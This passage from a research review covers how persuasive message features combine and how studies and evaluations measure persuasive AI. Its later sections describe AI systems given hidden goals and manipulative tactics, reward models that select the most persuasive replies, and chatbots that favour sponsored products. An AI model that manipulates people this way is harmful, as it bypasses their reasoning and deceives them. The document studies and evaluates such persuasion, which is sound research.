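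An interaction between two features is a moderator effect, since the story's effect is b₁ without the reminder and b₁ + b₁₂ with it. O'Keefe and Hoeken looked for conditions that moderate a feature's effect, and some of those conditions were properties of the message. Even the best conditions typically raised r only slightly. This is only weak evidence that interactions between features are small, because most of the conditions were not a second feature that a writer could add.

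### Three typical features in one letter

Several weak features could together give a writer a sizeable advantage, even if they don't strengthen each other. The typical feature in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review has an average r of 0.10. The median width of the prediction intervals is 0.536, which implies that true effects vary between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.137. If those effects follow a bell curve, the typical feature backfires in about 23% of uses.

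Now suppose a writer uses three such features, and that their effects add up on the r scale and vary independently of each other:

average = 3 × 0.10 = 0.30

standard deviation = √3 × 0.137 ≈ 0.24

Combining the features would backfire in about 10% of uses. The average effect grows in proportion to the number of features, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, because when one feature backfires, the others often make up for it. An r of 0.30 corresponds to the difference between persuading 65 readers in 100 and persuading 35.

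That 30-point gap exaggerates what most writers could gain, because it compares a letter that has the better version of all three features to one that has the worse version of all three. Writers who chose at random would get half of the choices right on average, so they would gain about 15 points from the research.

It is also doubtful that the effects are independent, because readers who dislike being pushed may react badly to all three features at once. If each pair of effects had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation would be 0.34 and the letter would backfire in about 19% of uses, not much less than with one feature. Effects also cannot add up indefinitely. If they did, ten typical features would give an r of 1, meaning that everyone who read one letter agreed and nobody who read the other did.

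Interactions between features matter even more. In the next table, the standard deviation is still 0.24, each feature's assumed effect is 0.10 when the other two are absent, and the assumed interaction is the same for all three pairs of features.

| Interaction for each pair (r) | Average r for all three | Uses that backfire |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | about 3% |
| 0 | 0.30 | about 10% |
| −0.05 | 0.15 | about 26% |
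| −0.10 | 0 | 50% |

With an overlap of 0.05 per pair, the three features together do only slightly better on average than one. They also backfire slightly more often, because the letter has three sources of variation instead of one. With an overlap of 0.10, the whole advantage is gone. A typical persuasion experiment is too small to detect either overlap reliably, so a writer who combines features that did well in separate tests can't know how much they overlap.

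### What combined programmes achieved

O'Keefe and Hoeken found no direct tests of combined message features, so they turned to behaviour-change programmes, which often combine techniques. The studies they cite had mixed results. In a review by Huis and colleagues of ways to improve hand hygiene, combinations did better than single measures. In a weight-loss trial by Jakicic and colleagues, participants who had wearable technology as well as a lifestyle programme did worse than those with the programme alone. In a study by Luszczynska and colleagues that tried to get people to eat more fruit and vegetables by strengthening their confidence that they could, adding help with planning made no difference.

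These studies show that adding a useful technique to a programme does not always improve it. But such programmes are only loosely comparable with messages. People have to use an activity tracker every day for months, while a story in a letter takes a minute to read, and losing weight is much harder than changing one's mind about a policy.

Some researchers have searched across many programmes for combinations that work. Dusseldorp and colleagues did this for behaviour-change techniques in 2014. A common method is meta-CART, which repeatedly divides studies by the techniques they used to find groups with different effects. *Which Combinations of Techniques and Modes of Delivery in Internet-Based Interventions* applied it to 47 online health programmes and reports one combination as synergistic, meaning the techniques strengthened each other. Programmes that helped people solve problems and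 also rewarded them for changing had an average effect of g = 0.23, compared with 0.13 for those that used problem-solving without rewards.

This is weak evidence of an interaction. The confidence intervals run from 0.08 to 0.38 and from 0.04 to 0.23, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Calculating b₁₂ would also require the effects of programmes with rewards but no problem-solving, and of programmes with neither. The most effective group, with an average of 0.43, used other combinations of techniques. Nobody randomly assigned techniques to programmes, so those with rewards may have differed in other ways, such as their budgets.

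A similar analysis in *Interventions to Promote Healthy Eating, Physical Activity and Smoking in Low-Income Groups* suggests that a technique can help or hurt depending on what accompanies it. Healthy-eating programmes tended to work better without feedback on people's behaviour, especially if participants tracked what they ate. But among programmes that gave feedback, those with face-to-face contact seemed to have stronger effects.

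*Behaviour Change Techniques in Weight Gain Prevention Interventions in Adults* found no detectable relationship between the number of techniques and weight in 29 programmes for preventing weight gain (p = 0.475). If the effects of techniques usually added up, programmes with more techniques should do better. The techniques may overlap, but it is also possible that designers use more of them when they expect participants to find change difficult.

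The number of possible combinations makes it hard to find out which ones work. *Which combinations of behaviour change techniques work best?* examined programmes on diet and exercise after breast cancer and identified 17,715 combinations of three to twelve techniques. For about half of them the evidence was sparse, because at most two studies had used the combination or fewer than 60% of the studies found a benefit. A single programme with twelve techniques contains 4,017 combinations of three or more. If the programme succeeds, researchers can't tell which combination was responsible without experiments that add and remove techniques separately.

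### Threats and ways to avoid them

The best-known claim that two message features strengthen each other concerns frightening messages. According to the *extended parallel process model*, a theory by the communication researcher Kim Witte, people respond to a threat according to how well they think they can deal with it. That depends on both *response efficacy*, which is how well the recommended action works (such as how reliably a vaccine prevents tetanus), and *self-efficacy*, which is the person's ability to carry it out (such as choosing a secure password). *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* explains that the theory predicts that people who feel able to deal with a danger will accept the message and protect themselves, while people who don't will defend themselves against the fear by rejecting the message. In the equation, b₁₂ should therefore be positive, and a threat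 on its own should do nothing or backfire.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) tested this prediction in *Threatening communication*, using only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently, in every combination, and measured behaviour. Across the six that qualified, stronger threats changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and higher efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was strong (d = 0.71). These experiments come close to the direct test that O'Keefe and Hoeken found missing, because threat strength and both kinds of efficacy are among their thirty features.

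The two figures also reveal something about the messages that had no significant effect. Start with a weak threat and low efficacy, and call the effect of adding efficacy alone E and the effect of adding threat alone T. A message with both can be reached by two routes, so

E + 0.31 = T + 0.71

and E must be 0.40 larger than T. (This is approximate, because averages from separate analyses need not add up exactly.) E and T therefore can't both be zero. Either information about efficacy helped somewhat without a strong threat, or a strong threat without efficacy backfired, or both, and six studies were too few to detect it. If E is not negative and T is not positive, the interaction lies between 0.31 and 0.71. That is about 0.15 to 0.33 in r, well above the effect of a typical feature.

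A larger meta-analysis casts doubt on the claim that threats work only when efficacy is high. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Frightening messages that said the recommended action works had an average effect of d = 0.35 on intentions and behaviour. Those that did not still had an effect of 0.18, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.27. Telling people that they were able to take the action made almost no difference (0.29 with this information and 0.31 without it). The meta-analysis did not settle whether a message needs both kinds of information, as some theorists hold, because the interaction between them could be due to chance (0.21, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.42).

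Some of the disagreement comes from what each team compared and measured. Bigsby and Albarracín included experiments that compared a frightening message with no message, so part of the 0.18 may be the effect of telling people anything at all about the danger. They also included intentions, while Peters and colleagues measured only behaviour. Leaving out information about efficacy also doesn't make people feel helpless. Most drivers, for example, already believe seat belts work, so a frightening message about crashes may not need to say so.

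Other reviewers found weaker interactions. According to Bigsby and Albarracín, de Hoog and colleagues' 2007 estimates of the interaction between threat and response efficacy ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 and were not significant. Few experiments are suited to the question. Of the 84 manuscripts in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, only 15 varied both threat and efficacy, and only one, by Wurtele and Maddux in 1987, varied the two kinds of efficacy separately.

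Critics, including Peters and colleagues, warn health campaigns against frightening people who doubt that they can protect themselves, while defenders of fear appeals point to the positive average effect. Both sides can agree that a campaign should include a solution, because telling people that the recommended action works is persuasive in its own right (average r = 0.198 in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review). They disagree about what happens when a campaign leaves the solution out. The evidence for an interaction is better here than for any other pair of features, but it comes mainly from six experiments.

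### Experiments that vary content and strategy

Language models should make it easier to run experiments that vary content and strategy independently, since they can write every combination of facts and strategies in a few minutes. Such experiments still seem to be rare. More often, researchers test several strategies, each alone, against a prompt that combines them all.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used this design in an experiment with 9,950 participations by UK adults. AI systems tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and pig welfare. A signature counted only if people entered their name and email address on the petition website. Seven of the prompts each described one strategy, such as appealing to emotion or helping the person plan when and how to act.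 The eighth described all seven strategies and let the AI system use any or none of them.

| Prompt | Increase in signing over the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| All strategies available | 23.7 |
| Planning when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Moving from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

AI systems given the combined prompt do seem to have combined strategies. People who had talked to them later reported above-average levels of most of the reactions the separate strategies were meant to produce, such as feeling emotion and having a plan.

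The combined prompt's lead is small, however. Each prompt had about 1,000 participants, so the 2.5-point difference between the top two prompts has a margin of error of roughly four points. Hackenburg and colleagues call the advantage over the best single strategies modest. One might expect a larger advantage if the effects of seven strategies simply added up.

But that expectation depends on how many people would have signed after talking to an AI system with no particular strategy, which the experiment didn't measure. Without that number, the results can't show whether the strategies overlap or strengthen each other. If ordinary persuasion would have added 16 points, planning contributed another 5.2 and commitment another 4.6. The expected total is then 25.8, and the combined prompt's 23.7 suggests overlap. If ordinary persuasion would have added 20 points, planning contributed only 1.2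 and commitment 0.6. The expected total is then 21.8, and 23.7 suggests that the strategies strengthen each other.

The effect of combining strategies may also depend on the outcome measured. In the earlier experiments on political opinions, a prompt that offered a choice of strategies persuaded less than one that simply asked for facts. For petitions, the prompt that offered a choice persuaded more. The two combined prompts contained different strategies, so the experiments don't show that combining works better for actions than for opinions, but a result for one may not hold for the other.

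Two other results from the earlier experiments come closer to testing an interaction. Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant interaction between their two methods of training models to persuade (p = 0.558). They did find one between the information prompt and the model: the prompt increased the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o more than that of the older GPT-4o. A strategy's effect can therefore depend on which model uses it. But the prompt also increased the number of claims more in the newer models, so the experiment did not hold content constant while changing strategy.

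In the sales conversations studied in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), customers chose a sponsored product more often when the AI system personalised its case for sponsored products more than its case for the others. This finding has the same problem as Charlie's compliments, because the system may have done this more with customers who were already easy to persuade.

A decisive experiment would cross facts with strategies, as in the four blood donation letters, and add plain versions of the facts and a control group. If content and strategy persuade mainly together, the interaction b₁₂ should be clearly positive for pairs that researchers had predicted would fit, large compared with b₁ and b₂, and present again when other people write new messages. If each part adds three or four points and the confidence interval for b₁₂ runs only from −1 to 1, the effects add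 up for practical purposes, and researchers can study content and strategy separately and then combine the best of each. A small experiment would probably produce an interval more like −5 to 5, which is too wide to distinguish these two possibilities, because detecting an interaction takes far more participants than detecting a separate effect of the same size.

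## Whether features predict which message will persuade

Whole messages may differ a good deal in persuasiveness even if no listed feature shows which one is better. Suppose that a blood service has twenty letters, and that the share of readers who agree varies between them with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Half of the letters tell a story and average 56%, and the other half use statistics and average 55%. (The numbers are invented.) Each kind's average lies 0.5 points from the overall average, so the share of the variation that this feature explains is

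0.5² / 3² ≈ 0.03

The other 97% lies between letters of the same kind. A writer who chose a story letter rather than a random one would gain half a point, while one who knew which letter was best would gain five to six. How much messages differ is therefore separate from how well features predict the difference. O'Keefe and Hoeken's review can't measure either, because its data come from pairs of messages that are as alike as possible apart from one feature.

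### Fourteen kinds of political argument

Most experiments on political rhetoric test one text on one issue. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, used many examples of each of 14 rhetorical elements, including appeals to expertise, metaphors, comparisons with other countries and attacks on opponents' motives. The examples covered 12 British policy issues, such as fracking, a sugar tax and a third runway at Heathrow. They prepared one argument for and one against every policy using each element, which gave 336 arguments. They edited passages from parliamentary debates where they could find them and wrote the rest themselves.

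In June 2019, 3,317 people each read four pairs of arguments and chose the more persuasive one in each pair, or said the two were about the same. The researchers then estimated a strength for every argument. Leaving ties aside, the model is

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B

strength = side of the issue + average for the element + the argument's own remainder

A difference of 0.5 in strength means that A wins about 62% of the time.

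Appeals to expertise had the highest estimated average effect, and attacks on motives and metaphors had the lowest. Most of the other averages were close together, and there is only a 53% probability that expertise is really the strongest of the fourteen kinds of argument. Arguments of the same kind differed in persuasiveness much more than these averages did. Comparisons with other countries were among the strongest arguments for nationalising the railways and among the weakest for closing large shops on Boxing Day. Some appeals to expertise were among the weakest arguments in the experiment. Metaphors were more consistent and mostly did poorly.

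This is what one would expect if a strategy works only with suitable content, but it doesn't prove it, because the experiment had only one text for each combination of element, issue and side. The comparison with other countries may have failed on Boxing Day shopping because such comparisons don't suit the subject, or because that text was weak. Researchers would need several texts for each combination to tell which. Each argument also used only one element, so the experiment can't show how elements work together.

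Blumenau and Lauderdale checked whether seven other properties of the texts, including readability, emotional language and the use of facts, predicted an argument's strength. Only length had a clear effect, with longer arguments doing better.

People may be wrong about what persuades them, so the researchers ran a second experiment that measured attitudes. The arguments' ratings strongly predicted how much the arguments changed the views of a different group. Differences between individual arguments therefore seem real, although the list of elements doesn't capture most of them. In a 2022 summary, Blumenau and Lauderdale conclude that rhetorical structure predicts persuasiveness "only to a limited extent".

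### Campaign advertisements

Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) studied election campaign advertisements in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. Swayable, a company that tests such videos for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in the United States, gave the researchers every test from 2018 and 2020 of a video about a candidate. These 146 experiments included more than 600 advertisements and about half a million people. Publication bias can't affect the results, because neither the campaigns nor Swayable chose which experiments to release.

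Participants watched either an advertisement or a public service video on an unrelated subject, such as smoking, and then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The experiments therefore measured absolute effects, given here in points on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two columns show advertisements one standard deviation below and above the average. "Down-ballot" elections are for offices below the presidency.

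| Elections | Average effect | Standard deviation of true effects | Weak advertisement | Strong advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, down-ballot | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 2020, down-ballot | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

*Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects several numbers in the article but none of its conclusions, so some of these figures may be slightly wrong.

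The differences are small in absolute terms, but a strong advertisement is at least twice as persuasive as a weak one. How much a campaign can gain from this depends on how well it can tell them apart. If true effects follow a bell curve, the expected gain from choosing one advertisement out of several, compared with picking at random, is roughly

gain = c × ρ × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the true effects and ρ is the correlation between the campaign's forecasts and those effects. The multiplier c depends on the number of options and is 1.16 for five. In a down-ballot race in 2020, a campaign with perfect forecasts would gain 1.16 × 1 × 0.5, or about 0.6 points, which is half the effect of an average advertisement. A rule that explained 4% of the variation would have a ρ of 0.2, since ρ² is the share explained, and would gain only about 0.1 points.

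To test whether features could provide such forecasts, Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants code each video for features that should matter according to theories of persuasion, such as its tone, who spoke, which emotions it was meant to arouse and whether it gave facts about the candidate's background or policies. They found limited evidence at best for any of the theories. Features that predicted larger effects in the 2018 down-ballot races did not do so in 2020, and even the theories with some support explained very little of the variation in effects.

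Poor coding doesn't fully explain the results, which were similar for the features that the assistants coded reliably. The assistants agreed well on the speaker's race and gender but poorly on how "pushy" a video was. A better explanation may be that voters interpret an advertisement in light of everything else they have heard. For example, a video about a candidate's experience may become more or less useful after an opponent attacks that experience.

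The archive is better evidence about forecasting than about the effect of adding a feature, because Swayable randomized which video each person saw but not the features of the videos. If campaigns used angry advertisements mainly for candidates whom voters already disliked, anger could make an advertisement more persuasive and still appear to have no effect.

### Practitioners' rules and judgements

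Hewitt and colleagues also tested campaign professionals' ideas about what works. Swayable's staff searched their notes and memories of meetings with campaigners for hypotheses that often came up. Some practitioners worried that pushy advertisements would put voters off or that cheap-looking ones would fail. Others thought an advertisement should ask explicitly for a vote. Neither these ideas nor the academic theories reliably predicted which advertisements were more persuasive.

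This tested practitioners' general rules, which may be worse than their judgement of particular advertisements. A consultant who has watched two videos might choose the better one without being able to say why. In Blumenau and Lauderdale's second experiment, one group's ratings of specific arguments predicted attitude change in another group, so people's reactions to specific texts can be informative. But each argument's rating came from an average of 79 comparisons, and a single expert's opinion would be much less reliable.

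Political experience didn't help much in writing arguments either. The arguments Blumenau and Lauderdale adapted from politicians' speeches were no more or less persuasive than the ones they wrote themselves.

Hewitt and colleagues recommend testing advertisements instead of relying on rules. In their simulations, campaigns often did best by spending more than 10% of their media budget on experiments. Real tests are less accurate than the perfect forecasts in the calculation above, because only several hundred people watched each video.

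### The Persuasion Index

A computer can measure dozens of features in thousands of texts, more than research assistants can code, and learn how to weigh them. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach, with 15 dimensions grouped under Aristotle's appeals to reason, character and emotion. For example, "evidence" belongs under reason, "politeness" under character and "scarcity and urgency" under emotion.

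The dimensions divide into 55 sub-features that a program detects with word lists and simple rules. For many of them, the score is

score = 1 − e^(−0.5m)

where m is the number of matches per 100 words or punctuation marks. A text with two matches scores 0.63, and further matches add less and less. The program can recognise that a text cites a source or uses "therefore", but not whether the source is reliable or the conclusion follows.

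Gong and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict persuasiveness from the 55 scores, using four public datasets. They compared it with GPT-4o, given only a short prompt, and with RoBERTa, an older language model that they trained on the same data. The last column below, calculated from the reported results, shows the accuracy of always giving the more common answer.

| Dataset | What counts as persuasive | Index | GPT-4o | RoBERTa | Always the same answer |
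|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKP | Crowd workers found it more convincing than another argument | 77.5% | 85.5% | 69.7% | about half |
| IBM | It received a higher quality rating than another argument | 59.0% | 65.0% | 54.3% | about half |
| Change My View | The person it answered said it had changed their view | 58.5% | 52.8% | 51.0% | about half |
| Anthropic | The reader's agreement rose by more than one point | 53.3% | 32.8% | 54.0% | about 67% |

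Gong and colleagues describe the index as competitive with the two language models, but the comparison is easy, as they partly acknowledge. They did little to improve either model's performance. On the Anthropic data, all three methods did worse than always answering "not persuasive". GPT-4o's accuracy was so low because it called nearly every argument persuasive. Of the arguments the index called persuasive, 36% had moved the reader, compared with 33% of all the arguments.

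The index did best at predicting which argument people would call convincing and worst at predicting who would change their mind. This is partly because individuals are hard to predict. If a letter persuades 60% of its readers, someone who knows this figure can still predict only 60% of the readers' responses correctly. The UKP result may also overstate the index's accuracy, because Gong and colleagues tested it on new pairs of arguments but not on new topics.

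Which features were associated with persuasion also depended on the dataset. Logical connections between sentences strongly predicted persuasion in the UKP data but had no detectable association with it in the other three datasets. Evidence had a clear positive association in the UKP and Change My View data and a weaker one elsewhere. "Engagement", which covers personal pronouns, direct address and signs of storytelling, had a negative association in all four. The index's success with the UKP arguments came partly from their length, which also stood out in Blumenau and Lauderdale's experiment. Longer arguments have room for more claims, so this may be further evidence that information density matters.

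The associations also varied by topic. Emphasising consequences was associated with winning in a debate about whether a bad father is better than none (coefficient 0.75), but with losing in one about honouring William Farquhar as the founder of Singapore (−0.60). Evidence had its largest coefficient, 1.48, in a debate about banning plastic bottles, where an argument's odds of winning were about 4.4 times as high when its evidence score was one standard deviation further ahead of its rival's. Each topic has only a sixteenth of the data on average, and several dimensions overlap, so some of this variation is probably noise.

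In the IBM data, the researchers analysed arguments for and against each proposal separately. Appeals to authority and explicit reasoning were more useful for supporting a proposal, while evidence and concessions were more useful for opposing it. Emotional language was the strongest positive predictor on both sides. Gong and colleagues conclude that persuasion depends on a combination of features that suits the context. However, their model adds up the features' separate contributions within each dataset, topic or side, so it shows that a feature's value changes with the subject but doesn't test whether two features strengthen each other.

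### Scoring an argument strategy by strategy

A language model can recognise strategies that word lists miss, such as a distraction from the main point. Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, used language models to judge pairs of replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view. Each pair contained two similar replies to the same post, only one of which had received a delta.

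The researchers used six strategies: attacks on reputation, justification, simplification, distraction, calls to action and manipulative wording. For each strategy, the language model wrote an analysis of whether and how the reply used it, then gave a persuasiveness score from 1 to 10. The researchers either averaged the six scores or trained a small neural network to combine them. They tested this with five language models on 807 pairs, where guessing would be right half the time.

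| Method | Accuracy, lowest to highest of five models |
|---|---|
| One overall score, from the reply alone | 53.8–56.7% |
| One overall score, with the original post | 59.0–62.0% |
| Six strategy scores, averaged | 60.6–62.8% |
| Six strategy scores, combined by a network | 61.3–64.5% |

Showing the model the original post improved its accuracy by about 3 to 6 points. This suggests that a reply's persuasiveness in these discussions depended partly on the post it answered, which is expected if a message has to suit its audience. With the post available, strategy scores and a trained network added another 1 to 6 points. Accuracy measured on 807 pairs has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

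The network is the part of the study that comes closest to testing combinations, because it can learn that one strategy works only alongside another. It did better than the plain average for all five models, but the difference was statistically significant only for OpenAI's o3 (p = 0.03). Even that improvement may have come simply from giving strategies different weights, since the plain average counts an attack on someone's reputation as much as a justification.

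Accuracy was generally higher for discussions of food, culture and religion than for politics and gender. Labruna and colleagues infer that persuasion strategies are more effective on the first three subjects, but lower accuracy shows only that the scores were worse at identifying the winner. Each topic had between 166 and 234 pairs, so many of the differences are within the margin of error. For o3 with the network, accuracy varied only from 64.4% to 66.1%.

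The network also did far better than simple prompts at predicting how much people gave to charity after a conversation. Its typical error was under 5, compared with more than 100 for the prompts. However, the network was trained on hundreds of earlier conversations, whereas the prompts used no such training. Much of its advantage could come from predicting amounts close to what people usually give.

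### Predicting a label and changing a mind

A program that predicts a dataset's labels may not have learned how to persuade anyone, because some labels have little to do with persuasion. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark from pairs of similar tweets by the same company and treated the tweet with more likes as the more persuasive one. But people often like a post because they already agree with it or find it funny.

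A delta is closer to real persuasion, because it records that someone said they had changed their view. But forum users choose which posts to answer, and nobody randomly assigns their replies. If people who know a subject well write longer replies and also choose better arguments, length would predict deltas, but padding a poor reply wouldn't make it more persuasive. To find out whether a feature persuades, researchers have to change it and compare the results in randomly assigned groups.

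### Choosing among whole replies

In experiments with 19 language models, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be, given the conversation so far. A model that scores replies in this way is called a *reward model*. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest.

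Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people to chatbots with or without this selection to measure its effect on opinions. Selection made two openly available Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive on average. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as that of the older GPT-4o. The gain was only about 0.63 points for models that companies had trained with their own methods. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves less to choose from and corresponds to a smaller σ in the formula for choosing advertisements.

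By the same formula, selection would have produced no gain if all 12 replies were equally persuasive, or if the scores were unrelated to persuasiveness. Because there was a gain, the replies must have differed in persuasiveness, and the reward model's scores must have reflected some of those differences. The name of the strategy doesn't capture these differences, because all 12 replies followed the same instructions, including the same strategy.

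Because the reward model scored each reply as a whole, its scores could reflect any combination of claims, wording and relevance to what the user had just said. The result is the best evidence so far that useful combinations may exist that aren't on any list of features. But the scores may instead have depended on a single quality that nobody had listed, such as clarity, so the result doesn't show that content and strategy strengthen each other.

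The gain might instead come mostly from picking replies with more claims. Selection did add claims, and it added more in the open models, where it also had the larger effect on opinion. But if each claim adds 0.30 points, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. Each extra claim would have to add about 2 points to explain all of it.

That rate comes from comparing different prompts and may not apply to replies written under the same one. The reward model may also have picked more convincing claims rather than more claims, although the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. Researchers could test whether the number of claims was the main reason by letting the reward model choose only among replies with the same number of claims. If most of the 2.32 points remained, the number of claims was not the main reason.

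## What evaluations of persuasive AI measure

Researchers evaluate persuasive AI systems in four main ways. They count the tactics a system uses, ask other language models to act as judges or listeners, measure changes in people's attitudes, or record what people do. These methods can rank the same systems differently, because a chatbot may use many persuasive tactics without convincing anyone.

### Counting tactics in transcripts

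In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) counted how often language models use persuasive techniques without being asked to persuade. They took 40 questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and had a language model play the person asking. They tested five models across 15 styles of user response, with and without instructions to persuade, for a total of 6,000 conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the models' replies using a list of 40 techniques.

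Of the 7,657 AI replies analysed for spontaneous persuasion, 7,654 contained at least one persuasion technique, and 68.9% appealed to logic. Of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts, 63.4% contained a technique and 22.6% appealed to logic.

A measure on which almost every reply scores positive can't distinguish dangerous systems from harmless ones. Appeals to logic were most common (82.0%) in the forum where people ask for simple explanations, so the label probably covers a lot of ordinary explanation. The chatbots' replies may also have been longer than the Reddit comments, which would give them more room for every technique.

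Changes in the counts are more informative. When the models were instructed to persuade, framing became 18.4 percentage points more common, and encouragement to reflect fell to 3.7% of replies. Counting tactics can therefore show how an instruction changes a system's behaviour. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that anyone was persuaded, and their simulated users had no real opinions to change.

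The Attempt to Persuade Eval, which Kowal, Timm and colleagues published in 2025, measures something narrower, whether a model tries to persuade people on harmful topics. A model scores well if it refuses and badly if it tries, regardless of how persuasive it is. The test is therefore useful for checking safeguards but not for measuring persuasive ability.

### Simulated listeners

Language models can also serve as the audience. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its test on *Bayesian persuasion*, a theory from economics in which a sender influences a rational listener by choosing what information to reveal.

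For example, suppose a donor thinks there is a 30% chance that a charity is effective, and gives only if the chance is at least 50%. If an audit always reveals the truth, the donor gives 30% of the time. The charity does better with a lenient auditor who passes every effective charity and three in seven ineffective ones. The charity then passes with a probability of

0.30 + 0.70 × 3/7 = 0.60

and a pass raises the donor's estimate to 0.30 / 0.60, or exactly 50%. The donor now gives 60% of the time, even though nobody has lied and the donor knows how lenient the auditor is. (The numbers are invented.)

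In Cheng and You's experiments, one language model argued for a claim taken from debate forums and similar collections, and another, Llama 3.1 8B, chose how far to agree. The persuader's score was the change in the listener's position. Stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, changed it more. Cheng and You also trained a model with three billion parameters until it performed about as well as much larger ones. Its improvement carried over to other simulated listeners, so it had not just learned one listener's weaknesses.

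To check the simulated listener, 45 people read 149 of the conversations and judged its reactions. Overall, they found that its opinions moved in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. But the check covered only one pair of models, and a reaction that looks reasonable to a reader may not be the one a person in the conversation would have had.

Cheng and You also cite a 2024 study by Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, in which language models' ratings of persuasiveness did not correlate well with human judgements. Simulated listeners are inexpensive enough that a developer can compare hundreds of versions of a system without misleading anyone, but the developer would still need to test the most promising or worrying versions on people.

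### People's opinions and actions

Google DeepMind researchers measured both opinions and actions in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option, while a control group read information cards. Everyone rated the belief again and then decided whether to make two commitments, one in principle and one involving money.

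The information cards also favoured one side, so these experiments measure a relative effect. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compared their AI persuaders with a chat on a neutral topic, which gives an absolute effect. A developer could make the same chatbot look much less persuasive by choosing a more persuasive control condition.

An average change in attitude also doesn't show how many people changed sides. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. These changes may not last, since most of the average effect had disappeared months later.

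Measuring behaviour avoids relying on what people say about their opinions. In the charity experiment described earlier, the share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI system than with the professional canvassers, and donors gave 12.9 pence more on average. However, in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) doubts that we can learn much about ordinary donations from people giving away part of a £1 bonus.

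Researchers can't simply raise the stakes to answer this objection, especially when they study harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to talk participants into decisions that really hurt them. They therefore used small losses as a stand-in, and nobody knows how well the results predict what would happen with large ones.

### Tactics without persuasion, and persuasion without tactics

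A system's total effect on a person can be written as

effect = Σ (uses of a tactic × effect of each use) + effect of everything else

where the sum covers every tactic on the evaluator's list. Counting tactics measures only the number of uses. It leaves out how well each use works, which may be negative, and everything that isn't on the list.

Suppose an evaluator scores chatbots by counting their use of flattery, urgency and social pressure. One chatbot uses none of these tactics and scores zero, but it tells readers who are worried about time that giving blood takes less than an hour, and persuades six more readers in a hundred. Another scores high because it uses all three in every reply, but it annoys as many people as it wins over and has no net effect.

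In earlier research, words that express conviction had helped to explain a language model's advantage over people. Hackenburg and colleagues counted these words and found that their AI systems used fewer of them than the human persuaders did but were more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, moral reframing and deep canvassing made chatbots less persuasive than a plain instruction did.

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether AI is more persuasive when it uses more manipulative cues. In one condition, they gave Gemini a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the goal without the tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent information. They then counted the manipulative cues in the conversations and compared the counts with changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. More frequent cues did not consistently go with more successful persuasion,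 and the results differed between subject areas and countries.

This result means that developers can't use a quick count of manipulative tactics to predict a model's influence before release. Some other counts, such as the number of fact-checkable claims, predict persuasion fairly well, but making claims isn't a manipulative tactic. A chatbot that persuades with relevant and accurate facts should score close to zero on a test for manipulation.

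There is still a good reason to count manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish *process harm*, which occurs whenever a system tries to bypass someone's reasoning, from *outcome harm*, which occurs when it succeeds and the person is worse off. On this view, a chatbot that threatens or deceives people has done something wrong even if they ignore it. The number of attempts is therefore evidence of process harm. A change in belief isn't evidence of manipulation, because honest arguments also change beliefs.

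### The meta-analysis of AI and human persuaders

Researchers can also pool measurements of attitudes and behaviour from different experiments. Hölbling and colleagues combined 12 comparisons between language models and people, taken from seven studies, and found an average difference of g = 0.02. The confidence interval runs from −0.048 to 0.093, so a large average advantage for either side is unlikely in the kinds of experiment they included.

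The results varied a good deal, and Hölbling and colleagues looked for reasons. The model, the format (a conversation or a single message) and the topic each made no significant difference when analysed separately. When analysed together, they explained 81.93% of the variation between true effects, and several became significant. This seems to support the view that factors matter more in combination than alone.

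The evidence is too thin for that conclusion. The seven studies were as follows:

| Model | Format | Topic | What researchers measured | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
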